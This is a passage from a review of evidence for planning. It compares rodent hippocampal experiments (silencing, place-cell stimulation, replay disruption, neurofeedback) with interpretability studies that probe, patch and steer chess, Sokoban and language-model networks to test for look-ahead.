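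The drug acts for hours, so its timing can't be used to identify which stage failed. A rat that remembered its first choice and the reward, but forgot which port had just delivered the reward, would show much the same loss even if its planning were intact. The task also changes the rewards but never the links between ports, so a rat could solve it with a successor representation. In that case, the drug may have impaired the use of a stored map of outcomes rather than a step-by-step simulation.

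### Silencing the hippocampus before the rat sets off

In *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2026) limited the silencing to the time just before a choice. Their arena was 1.6 metres square and contained six bowls of sand. Each day, food was available in one of the bowls, and the rat had six trials to learn which. About 90 minutes later, it had to find the same bowl again. Before each trial, it waited in a start box at the edge of the arena until a door opened.

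Gobbo and colleagues trained rats to solve this task in two ways. Allocentric navigation uses the positions of landmarks, while egocentric navigation uses directions relative to the animal's body, such as "ahead and to the right". Rats in the allocentric version started from different boxes, so no single run would work every time. Rats in the egocentric version started from the same box all day, and trained for the first 18 sessions with curtains around the arena to hide the landmarks.

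Several tests confirmed that the two groups of rats had learned different methods. When curtains hid the landmarks, the allocentric rats' performance fell to chance, while the egocentric rats did as well as before. The egocentric rats also ran correctly when the experimenters rotated both the start and the food by 180 degrees. The allocentric rats could find the food from a start box they had not used that day.

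#### Activity in the start box

The researchers first recorded CA1 cells with miniature microscopes, which detect the rise in calcium that accompanies firing. Many of the cells active in the ten seconds before a rat left the start box had place fields at one of the bowls, up to 1.5 metres away. Most of these cells represented a single bowl in allocentric rats, but they often represented two or more in egocentric rats.

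Cells for the correct bowl were more active before correct trials than before errors. Cells for the bowl the rat would visit first were active more than chance would predict, even before errors. They were also active before the first trial of the day, when the rat could not know where the food was. In allocentric rats, their share grew as departure approached. Many of the same cells were active when the rat started from a different box, so they seem to represent the destination rather than a particular path.

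Within the limits of the method, this activity resembles goal coding more than replay. The microscope took 20 images a second, so a replay lasting a tenth of a second would span two images. Gobbo and colleagues could see which places the cells represented but not whether the cells fired in the order of a path, and they do not claim to have recorded replay or theta sequences.

#### The effect of the light

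In a second set of rats, Gobbo and colleagues gave CA1 cells a protein called JAWS, which suppresses firing under red light. Control rats received a fluorescent protein that does not affect firing. The light came on when the rat received a food pellet in the start box and stayed on until the rat left, at least 35 seconds later. The researchers used the light only during the choice trials, so the rats learned the day's location with a working hippocampus.

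The score for each trial was 1 − k/5, where k is the number of wrong bowls the rat dug in before finding the right one. A rat that searches at random averages 2.5 errors and a score of 0.5. Trained rats scored about 0.95, or roughly one error in four trials.

Silencing in the start box lowered the scores of the nine allocentric rats, though not to chance. It had no effect on the eight egocentric rats or on either control group. Allocentric rats with JAWS also took longer to set off and to reach the food, especially in later sessions in which the light stayed on during the run. Keeping the light on for the whole trial lowered the allocentric rats' scores slightly further, but the difference was not significant.

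This experiment comes closer than any other disruption experiment to showing that a rat uses hippocampal activity to decide where to go. The timing of the light rules out a failure to learn the location. The egocentric rats were unimpaired, which rules out a general effect of the light on movement, motivation or the ability to remember that there was food to find. The hippocampus could work again once the rat left the box, so the errors must come from disrupting something that normally happens before the rat leaves.

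The disrupted process could be recall, since a rat that couldn't remember the day's location would make the same errors as one that remembered it but couldn't plan a route. It could also be orientation, because the experimenters disoriented the rats before placing them in the start box. A rat that navigates by landmarks has to work out which box it is in, while one that navigates egocentrically can make the same run from any box. But if orientation were the whole problem, the rats should have done much better when the light went off at the door than when it stayed on, because they could have taken their bearings in the arena.

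The silencing was also not specific to ripples. It reduced other CA1 firing too and probably affected theta activity. Gobbo and colleagues chose continuous light partly because replay can occur without ripples, and ripple-triggered disruption would miss those events. But with continuous light they could not tell which pattern of activity the rats needed. In anaesthetised rats, the light suppressed most recorded cells, but some kept firing. These cells, or the parts of the hippocampus that the light did not reach, may explain why the allocentric rats still performed above chance.

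In their egocentric rats too, the cells active before the rats set off represented the bowl they would visit first more often than chance would predict. Yet these rats chose just as well when the light silenced those cells. Activity can therefore match the next choice without being necessary for it, and recordings alone don't reveal whether it is.

### When another system can take over

According to the argument from necessity, an animal that chooses badly when some hippocampal activity is disrupted normally uses that activity to choose. This holds only if the disruption removes nothing else that the choice requires. The reverse argument, that an animal that still chooses well does not normally use the activity, is weaker because another brain region may have taken over.

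In 1996, Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats to reach food on a cross-shaped maze, then started them from the opposite arm, where going to the same place and making the same turn led to different arms. Early in training, most rats went to the same place, and later most made the same turn. When Packard and McGaugh inactivated part of the striatum in the later stage, the rats went back to choosing the place, which showed that they had kept both methods.

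Similarly, the rats that found Pfeiffer and Foster's Home well while their hippocampus was silenced may have used a method that intact rats do not need. A brief disruption at unpredictable moments gives other regions less chance to compensate than a drug that acts all day. Gobbo and colleagues' result is therefore more informative about normal choice. Deceuninck and Kloosterman's null result is also hard to dismiss as compensation, because the disruption varied from trial to trial in the first task.

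A change to Gobbo and colleagues' task could help to separate recall from planning. After the rats have learned the day's location, the experimenters could block the direct path with a transparent barrier, visible from the start box, on half of the choice trials. The rat would have to recall the same bowl on every trial but would need a new route only on the barrier trials. If silencing in the start box removes only recall, the rat should choose the wrong bowl equally often with and without the barrier. If it also removes planning, a rat that heads for the right bowl should still run into the barrier or take an unnecessarily long detour.

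## Changing which place is represented

Silencing a rat's hippocampus can make the rat choose badly, but it is hard to tell from a bad choice which process failed. An experimenter can learn more by changing which place the hippocampus represents and predicting the rat's choice. Suppose a rat in an eight-armed maze is about to enter arm 3, where it has found food. If the experimenter makes it forget where the food was, its wrong choices should be spread over the other seven arms. If she instead makes its hippocampus represent arm 6, and represented places guide choice, its wrong choices should mostly be arm 6. A general loss of memory, attention or motivation would not cause a bias towards arm 6, and neither would another brain region taking over from the hippocampus.

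This kind of test also avoids a problem with interrupting ripples. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* points out that interruption might impair learning by blocking replay, by disturbing the ripple state in general, or by damaging memories that the active cells already store. An experimenter can instead keep the amount of disturbance the same and vary only which place is represented.

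### Stimulating chosen place cells

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) did this in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*. Their mice ran on a wheel, with their heads held still, through a virtual corridor two metres long. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to stop in a reward zone near the far end, stay there for three seconds and lick at least three times. It failed the trial if it licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the end wall.

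Robinson and colleagues imaged about 600 CA1 cells per session with a microscope, identified which had place fields, and then used a laser to make selected cells fire optogenetically. Each time the mouse passed the middle of the corridor, the laser stimulated one group of cells for about a second. Depending on the session, these cells had place fields in the reward zone, place fields near the start, or no place fields. The laser targeted about 49 reward-zone cells per session, of which about 15 responded.

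Stimulating reward-zone cells made the mice lick more in the middle of the corridor, where licking brought no reward (12 sessions in eight mice, p = 0.01). The increase was larger in sessions where more of the targeted cells responded. Stimulating cells without place fields did not increase licking there, although more cells responded in those sessions. Stimulating start-zone cells did not increase it either. Instead, the mice spent more time beyond the reward zone, as if they had misjudged how far they had come.

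This is strong evidence that place cells guide behaviour, because activating cells for different places had different effects, each suited to the place. Some CA1 cells encode reward and not location, which could weaken this evidence, but Robinson and colleagues estimate that the laser activated only one or two of them per session.

The experiment is much weaker evidence of planning. A mouse that represented the reward zone as a place ahead of it should have kept running. These mice licked where they were, as a mouse would if it thought it was already in the reward zone. A habit of licking in that zone would be enough to explain this. The mice were also running along a corridor with no paths to choose between when the laser came on.

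Other experimenters reactivate a memory instead of a place. They tag the cells that are active during an experience, which lets them switch those cells on later. In *Dentate gyrus ensembles gate context-dependent neural states and memory retrieval*, mice had learned about different scents in different surroundings. Experimenters then put them in a new box with two scented wells. Untreated mice dug equally in both, but mice whose tagged cells were switched on with a drug dug more in the well whose scent went with the tagged surroundings. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports a similar effect in mice searching for an escape hole. Experimenters tagged cells in infant mice while the mice learned where the hole was, then stimulated those cells for three minutes before testing the same mice as adults. The mice searched the correct zone more than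 two of the three other zones.

In both cases the reactivated memory influenced a choice. But the experimenters switched on a whole memory for minutes or longer, so they could not tell whether the animal considered a particular path before it moved.

### Blocking or rewarding one place during sleep

Experimenters can also target activity that represents a particular place during sleep, when a rat's hippocampal activity has little to do with where the rat is. Gridchyn, Schoenenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Assembly-Specific Disruption of Hippocampal Replay Leads to Selective Memory Deficit*, taught rats where to find food on two boards full of holes, A and B. While the rats slept, a computer decoded within milliseconds which board their hippocampal activity represented. It triggered a light that silenced the cells when the activity represented A, and did nothing when it represented B.

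After waking, the rats had trouble finding the food on board A but not on board B. Each rat served as its own control because it had learned both boards before the same sleep session. Poor sleep or general damage to the hippocampus should have impaired the rat's memory of both boards.

The lost memory still existed in some form. IST Austria, where the researchers worked, reports in *The librarian of memory* (2020) that the place cells that had represented the food on board A did not fire when the rats searched for it again. Once the rats had relearned the location, the same cells represented it as before. Jozsef Csicsvari, the senior researcher, concludes that replay helps the hippocampus select the right memory later but is not needed to stabilise it. If so, replay would be as useful to a rat that remembers the place and takes a familiar route there as to one that plans.

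In *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells in navigation*, De Lavilléon, Lacroix and colleagues (2015) changed the value of a place, rather than removing content by blocking replay. They recorded one place cell in each of five mice as the mice explored an open arena. During the next hour of sleep, spikes from that cell triggered a pulse, two milliseconds later, to the medial forebrain bundle, a fibre tract that animals will work to stimulate. Each mouse received nearly 600 pulses on average, almost all in non-REM sleep.

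When the mice woke and returned to the arena, they spent four to five times as long in the cell's place field as before and reached it sooner. All five mice changed in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in 16, so the evidence depends more on the size of the effect than on the number of animals. Two other mice, for which the pulses turned out not to be rewarding, developed no preference. The preference had weakened by the third and fourth trials, as expected if the mice went to the place for a reward and did not find one.

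The mice cannot have gone there out of habit, because they had never received a reward in that place. Stored values would not easily explain the direct approach either, because the pulses followed activity for a single place and the mice had made no rewarded runs that could spread its value to nearby places. A successor representation would explain it, because the pulses changed a reward but not the paths. Robinson and colleagues also object that the pulses would have rewarded activity elsewhere in the brain that coincided with the cell's spikes.

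### Rats that control the represented place

If a rat plans, it should be able to represent a place other than its current location when that is useful. Two groups tested this by rewarding rats for representing such places.

Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, put rats on a treadmill in a virtual arena. The rats first ran to a series of visible goals for about 40 minutes, while the researchers trained a decoder to estimate their location from their hippocampal activity. The researchers then disconnected the treadmill. In one task, the rat's position in the arena followed the decoded location, so the rat could reach a goal only by producing the hippocampal activity associated with being there. In the other, the rat stayed at the centre of the arena and the decoded location moved an object.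 The rat received a drink for as long as the object touched the goal.

Three rats learned both tasks and a fourth learned neither. The three took 15.1 seconds on average to reach a goal in the first task, compared with 6.9 seconds when running, and some of the extra time came from the decoder's delay. Lai and colleagues also kept the decoded paths but shuffled the goals. The paths would have taken much longer to reach the shuffled goals, so the rats were not just wandering around the map. In the second task, rats often guided the object or held it in place while standing still, once for 44 seconds.

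The goal was in view throughout, and the rats usually turned towards it, so the decoded location may have followed their attention, much as theta sweeps follow a moving target. In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) removed the visible goal. Six rats explored a two-armed maze and then stayed near a port in a central box, from which they could see only the beginnings of the arms. When a decoder detected a rat's hippocampus representing the far end of the target arm, a tone sounded and the rat could collect milk at the port. The target arm switched every three days.

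Activity representing the target became about twice as common as in earlier sessions, when the same rats earned milk by turning their heads. Activity representing the nearer part of the target arm did not increase. Activity representing the opposite arm also became more common over the weeks, perhaps because that arm had previously been the target.

Of the representations that earned a reward, 65% to 75% were of the target alone or jumped straight to it. Only 1% to 4% ran the length of the arm, as a simulated journey would. Only 6% to 11% of target representations occurred during ripples, and those did not reliably become more common with training. Lai and colleagues' rats likewise did not depend on the bursts of firing in which replay usually occurs. Rats can therefore learn to call up a remote place, as a planner must, but nobody has shown that they can choose what they replay.

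Neither experiment tested whether a represented place guides choice. In Lai and colleagues' tasks, the experimenters had programmed a computer to move the rat in response to the representation. Coulter and colleagues' rats represented the end of an arm and then put their noses in the central port. A rat that automatically approached any place its hippocampus represented would have headed for the arm. Staying at the center fits planning better than automatic approach, because the rats knew that the arms no longer gave milk, but they could also have learned to stay over many sessions.

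### More ripples before a choice

Rats can also learn to produce more ripples when the training doesn't constrain what the ripples represent. In *Neurofeedback training can modulate task-relevant memory replay rate in rats*, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2024) trained four rats in the eight-armed maze where replay had failed to predict the next choice. At one of the two ports in the central box, the rat now had to wait until it produced a large ripple. At the other, it waited for a similar time regardless of its ripples. After either wait, it chose an arm.

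Ripples before the reward became about twice as frequent at the first port as at the second, but the rats returned to a known goal equally often after both kinds of wait and searched for a new one equally well. This may be partly because the extra ripples added little to the total. The trained rats left the ports sooner after their reward than four untrained rats did, and the two groups produced about the same number of ripples per visit. But within the trained group, replay of distant parts of the maze was still somewhat more frequent on trials that required a ripple, and the choices that followed were no better.

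The content of replay also stayed the same, including the bias towards old goals. If replay influences choice through the places it represents, more replay with the same content should do little to change the rat's choices. The null result is therefore evidence against the idea that more replay improves choices, but very weak evidence against the idea that replaying a particular arm makes the rat more likely to go there.

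### Replacing one future path with another

No published experiment has switched the future path an animal represented while it paused before a choice, and found that the animal then took the new path. The closest recent work is *Hippocampal engrams configure prefrontal context representations to guide flexible decisions*. Experimenters tagged hippocampal cells while mice followed one of two decision rules, then reactivated those cells during later decisions. This changes which rule the mouse applies, not which path it considers.

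The missing experiment could use a T-maze with a little food in the left arm and more in the right, so that the rat usually turns right. On a random half of the trials, when the rat pauses at the junction, the experimenter suppresses the cells that represent the right arm and activates those for the left arm in the order the rat would pass through their place fields. Before some sessions, she carries the rat to the end of the left arm and lets it discover that the food is gone. Comparing sessions with and without this step separates planning from other ways the activity could affect the rat.

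| Effect of representing the left arm | If the left arm has food | If the rat knows it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| None, because another region makes the choice | Turns right as usual | Turns right as usual |
| Triggers an approach by habit | Turns left more often | Turns left more often |
| Makes the rat take itself to be in the left arm | Looks for food on the spot | Tries to leave the arm |
| Informs the choice through the expected outcome | Turns left more often | Does not turn left more often |

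Activating the same cells in a scrambled order would show whether the rat needs the path or only the destination. The experimenter should also keep testing the rat on later trials, because Nalluru and colleagues suggest that replay may train the animal's model of the world instead of determining its next choice. In that case, the inserted path might have no effect until later.

The main technical obstacle is speed, as it is for interrupting ripples. Coulter and colleagues' decoder averaged activity over 30 milliseconds and took about another 30 to produce a result. By then, a replay lasting 100 milliseconds would be more than half over. The experimenter could avoid this delay by stimulating as soon as the rat stopped, but would not know which path, if any, the stimulation had replaced.

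Inserting the new path is also too slow at present. Robinson and colleagues' laser stimulated five groups of cells in turn for 100 milliseconds each, but to imitate a replay, each group would have to fire for about 20 milliseconds. Their microscope took 30 images a second, which was too slow to confirm that the cells fired in the right order. Electrodes are fast enough to record the order, but they do not show the experimenter where to aim the laser.

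Stimulation also changes the map that the experimenter relies on. In Robinson and colleagues' experiment, many place cells had shifted their fields after ten minutes of stimulation (about 19 trials), including cells that had not responded to the laser. The mice also began to slow down before the point where the laser came on, so they had learned to anticipate it. An experimenter might therefore get only a few clean trials from each session.

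If the rat went on turning right, the experimenter would still have to show that the stimulation had worked. She could check whether other left-arm cells, which the laser did not target, also became active. Robinson and colleagues tried a similar check and found no significant change in the rest of the population, but they had left out the targeted cells and their neighbours, which removed almost all the cells for the start and the reward zone.

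A simpler experiment is possible with existing methods. Rats trained the way Coulter and colleagues trained theirs could wait behind closed doors, with food in both arms. On some trials the doors would open as soon as the rat represented the target arm, and on others at a random moment. If the rat entered the target arm more often on the first kind of trial, its choice would at least follow a representation the experimenter had asked for. But the rat would still produce the representation itself, so whatever made it represent that arm might also make it go there.

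## Tests of planning that carry over to artificial networks

Changing the future that a rat's brain represents and observing the choice that follows is very difficult, but the same kind of test is routine in artificial neural networks. Researchers can read every number in the network, change any of them, and rerun the network from the same starting point to see what difference the change makes. They have used these methods to look for planning in networks that play chess, solve puzzles and write rhymes.

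### Probes and patching

An activation is the number a unit in a network outputs for a given input. Activations are the nearest equivalent of firing rates, and researchers decode them similarly. A probe is a simple decoder trained on activations. The usual probe scores each possible answer by multiplying every activation by a weight and adding up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest score.

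A probe trained to predict a chess network's later moves might succeed even if the network never represents those moves, because the activations also contain the position of the pieces, from which the probe could compute them. Researchers therefore train a second probe on the raw input or on the activations of an untrained copy of the network, and measure how much more accurate the first probe is.

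Activation patching can show that a network uses the information a probe finds, which even an accurate probe can't show. Researchers replace some of the activations produced by one input with those produced by another and observe how the output changes. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) did this with language models, networks trained to predict how a text continues. They gave a model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "a sudden sense of fright". When they replaced the activations at "fright" with those from the same line ending in "fear", the model wrote a second line ending in "appear". Two related methods are ablation, which sets activations to zero, and steering, which adds a fixed pattern to them.

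### Five tests

The animal experiments suggest five tests for a signal that might be part of planning:

1. Researchers can identify the future content without using the choice it is meant to explain, as they can with a place-cell decoder.
2. The content appears before the choice and predicts it case by case, including errors, as the orbitofrontal signal for a rat's next well did.
3. The signal works for new combinations of start and goal, as hippocampal sequences did when rats set off for Home from a new starting point. Stored routes would not be enough for this.
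4. Changing the content redirects behaviour to match, and does not merely make it worse.
5. The same change leaves habitual tasks alone, as silencing the hippocampus did in rats that could reach the food by a fixed run.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes an early use of patching to look for foresight. The researchers studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. They removed the search. The network proposes a move after processing the position once, so any looking ahead had to happen inside it.

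The test used 22,500 chess puzzles, chosen from 900,000 chiefly because this network solved them and a weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook move to h4. The network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

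To test this, Jenner and colleagues changed each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the network preferred a different move. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time, and measured how far this lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. In layer 10 of 15, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The changed square and the first move's destination also matter, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, patching the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to cut 50% to 37%.

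They also traced how this information reached the first move. The network is a transformer, and its attention heads copy information from one square of the board to another. One head often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Removing that link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained copy of the network.

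The network therefore uses information about a later move in thousands of different positions. However, the probe must be given the first move before it can predict the third, so its prediction depends on the choice of first move. As in a disruption experiment, patching made the correct move less likely but was not shown to make the network switch to a move suited to a different future. Jenner and colleagues also excluded the puzzles that the network got wrong, because they could not tell which line of play it might have evaluated.

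*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated earlier analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to test whether look-ahead fails there or is overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. In such cases, the network could represent a good continuation without using it to choose a move, so the represented future would not predict the choice.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

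Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined whether a recurrent network trained on Sokoban had learned to plan. The training was "model-free" because the network learned from rewards without being given a model of the game.

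The network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board, and updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict from a single square's activations whether, and in which direction, the agent would next push a box off that square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself. The decoded directions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start of a level, the decoded plan came to match its later moves more closely, as one would expect if the network was still working on the plan.

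They then changed the agent's plan by steering, which means adding the probe's weights for the new plan to the activations. Suppose a square has two activations, 1 and 2, and the probe's weights are 2 and −1 for "right" and 0 and 1 for "never". The score for "right" is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0 and the score for "never" is 2, so the probe predicts "never". Adding the weights for "right" changes the activations to 3 and 1. The scores become 5 and 1, so the probe predicts "right". The arithmetic guarantees this change in prediction, so the agent's next moves are the informative result.

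Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the necessary direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, with the rates for random patterns of similar strength in brackets.

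| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| The route of a box | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

General damage cannot explain these results, because the agent still solved the levels. But the levels were hand-built and offered an obvious alternative. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network on hard levels from a standard collection. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. They scored it against the agent's own moves, including its mistakes, but gave no separate figure for the mistakes.

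Changing the direction represented for a box sent the box that way in 49% of cases. The success rate rose to 82% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box. Changing the direction represented for the agent worked in only 7% of cases, or 21% when any of the three directions could count. The plan therefore seems to be mainly about where the boxes will go. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually found a better plan and followed it.

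The agent also tended to walk in circles early in a level, although every step reduced its reward. The decoded plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and six forced pauses at the start of the level removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The agent seems to have learned to delay while its plan was unfinished, much as Tolman's rats stopped at a difficult junction.

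Later work has uncovered much of the mechanism. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's 96 channels, where a channel is one of a layer's 32 activations taken across the whole board. In 59 of them, high values trace future paths. A high value in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a plan in four steps, which overlap in time:

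1. Short pieces of path appear next to the boxes and targets.
2. The connections between channels extend each piece a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. An obstacle produces a negative value, which spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps, so that another path can grow.
4. Where two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

The connections encode where each push leads, which a network that only stored sequences of moves would not need. They also make it possible to interpret the channels without matching them to the agent's choices. Erasing the information that the 59 path channels carried from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

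Bush and colleagues found that the agent also formed plans in new situations, including levels with extra boxes and levels where walls appeared or disappeared during play. Strengthening the path-extending connections by 40% allowed a network trained on boards ten squares wide to solve one 40 squares wide.

It is less clear whether the network compares complete plans. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and did not find one, so the network may mostly repair a single plan until it works. None of these studies tested whether the same interventions would disrupt a task that the network performs by habit.

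### A rhyme chosen before the line is written

A language model produces text one token (a word, part of a word or a mark such as a line break) at a time, and has separate activations for each token. It could write a rhyming couplet without planning by choosing the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the second line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, sometimes chooses the word before then.

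Researchers trained a second network to reproduce a language model's internal calculations using 30 million features. Few features are active at any moment, and researchers can identify what many of them represent from the texts that activate them. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", three words before the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the wording changed to suit "habit".

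In another test, they suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green" taken from a different poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. They then activated "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a first line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The line no longer rhymes, but it makes sense and leads naturally to its last word. A stored couplet could not explain this, because the inserted words were unrelated to the first lines.

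The evidence is weakest on whether the features for planned words predict what the model writes. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. They did not test whether the features predict the last word when the model fails to rhyme. The finding that only the line break matters comes from a single poem.

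### Other language models and the effect of size

A cell in the prefrontal cortex that seems to represent a goal may instead be holding the memory of a cue, and the same confound arises when a model writes a couplet. There, the cue is the last word of the first line. Changing the activations at that word may only change which word the model rhymes with. Changing them at the line break is a better test of whether the model has already prepared a rhyme.

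In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested steering at the last word and at the line break in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They averaged the activations for first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another, and used the difference to steer the model on new lines. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the line break had a strong effect in only two, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

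Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in models of this size, partly because the words before the rhyme changed too. When they steered a model from "-ing" to "-ight", the line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to complete the second line. It supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line do lead up to the rhyme. But a model could write such a line by attending to the cue at each word, without choosing a rhyme at the start.

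Patching experiments by Ma and Rui suggest that most models refer back to earlier text. Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one position in every layer, using five pairs of first lines and 20 completions per pair. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the new rhyme.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
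| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could still decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of all three families. In most of these models, that information had almost no effect on the rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads copied the rhyme information from the last word to the line break about halfway through the layers. Patching only what these heads copied had 90% of the effect of patching all the activations at the line break in the best single layer.

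Smaller models can appear to plan when they are not. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) inserted words at the line break in models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. In one set of 720 lines, the inserted word became the first word of the new line 703 times, and the rhyme did not change to match it. For example, inserting "around" typically produced lines like "Around the beach he soon found out", where "out" still fitted the original rhyme. Jacopin also patched the line break with activations from a poem that was identical except for the cue word. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, but the difference was not significant. Inserting a word's feature can therefore make the word more likely immediately without creating a plan to reach it later.

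*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Steering on features for a rhyme sound changed the rhyme in the larger models, but the new second lines did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. The models wrote most of the line before retrieving the rhyme sound from the earlier text. This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' findings, but the two groups measured different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the earlier words in the line.

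Larger size appears to help but is not sufficient. Among the Gemma 3 models, only the largest used the line break. Gemma 2 9B also used it, but Llama 3 70B, the largest open model in these experiments, did not. There are too few positive cases to tell whether the difference comes from the models' design or their training.

### "A", "an" and the test of habit

Hanna and Ameisen also used a simpler task that comes close to testing whether an intervention spares habits. A model completes a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", but to write "an" the model must already represent the noun. "A" is far more common in English, so a model can often use it correctly by default.

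The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model correctly wrote "an" more than 80% of the time. Ablating the features for the upcoming noun made "an" less likely where it was correct, but hardly affected sentences that needed "a". Multiplying the same kind of features by five helped models that had wrongly written "a", but multiplying random features did not.

The ablation thus impaired the choice that depended on a future word and left the default choice intact. But it tested foresight of only one word, and both choices belong to the same task. A stronger test would change a represented rhyme or route and then check whether an unrelated habit also changes. Maar and colleagues found suggestive evidence in Gemma 2 9B, where two attention heads that carry much of the rhyme information contribute little to answering questions. They did not test whether changing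 those heads affects the answers.

### How the networks compare with rats

| Test | Chess network | Sokoban networks | Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Rhymes in open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content identified independently of the choice | Partly passed: the probe needs the first move | Passed | Passed | Partly passed: the signal may reflect the cue |
| Content predicts each choice in advance, errors included | Not tried on errors in 2024 | Passed, without separate figures for errors | Not tried | Not tried on errors |
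| Works for new combinations of start and goal | Passed | Passed | Passed with inserted words | Passed in two Gemma models |
| Changing the content redirects behaviour to match | Not tried | Passed | Passed | Passed in two Gemma models, weak or failed in the others |
| The same change spares habitual tasks | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried with rhymes; Qwen3 passed a simpler version with "a" and "an" |

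Experiments on artificial networks now provide much stronger evidence than experiments on rats that a represented future can redirect a choice. The Sokoban agent followed a route that researchers had written into its activations and still solved the puzzle. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a new line ending in a word that researchers had inserted into its activations. In the closest rodent result, stimulating place cells made mice lick for a reward, but the mice did not have to choose between paths.

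Researchers can also be more certain of what they changed in a network than in a brain. When Jacopin replaced activations with exact copies of themselves, the output stayed the same in all 42 runs, so the procedure had no side effects. Stimulating a mouse's place cells, by contrast, can shift the place fields that the experimenter relies on. In the Sokoban network, researchers have traced the plan to the connections that build it, which nobody has done for a hippocampal sequence.

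Rats still provide better evidence on errors and habits than artificial networks do. The Sokoban work lacks an experiment that would be fairly easy to run, in which researchers train the network to repeat one fixed series of moves in a particular level, alongside its usual puzzles, and then erase its path channels. If the channels are used for planning, the network should fail the puzzles but still complete the fixed series.

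## Where the comparison with the brain misleads

Researchers test artificial networks with methods taken from animal experiments, but the same result can be weaker evidence of planning in a network than in a rat. A place cell fires mainly for the rat's own position, so a burst of firing across place cells that traces a path ahead of the rat needs an explanation. A language model learns to predict text, so its activations should contain some information about later words.

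### Why a language model holds information about later words

When a model has read "The capital of Texas", the next word is probably "is", but the activations may already represent "Austin". Hanna and Ameisen use this example to explain why finding "Austin" there is not yet evidence of planning. The model can write "is" without knowing the capital, so "Austin" may play no part in choosing "is". They count a representation as a plan only if it causes the later word and also shapes the words leading up to it.

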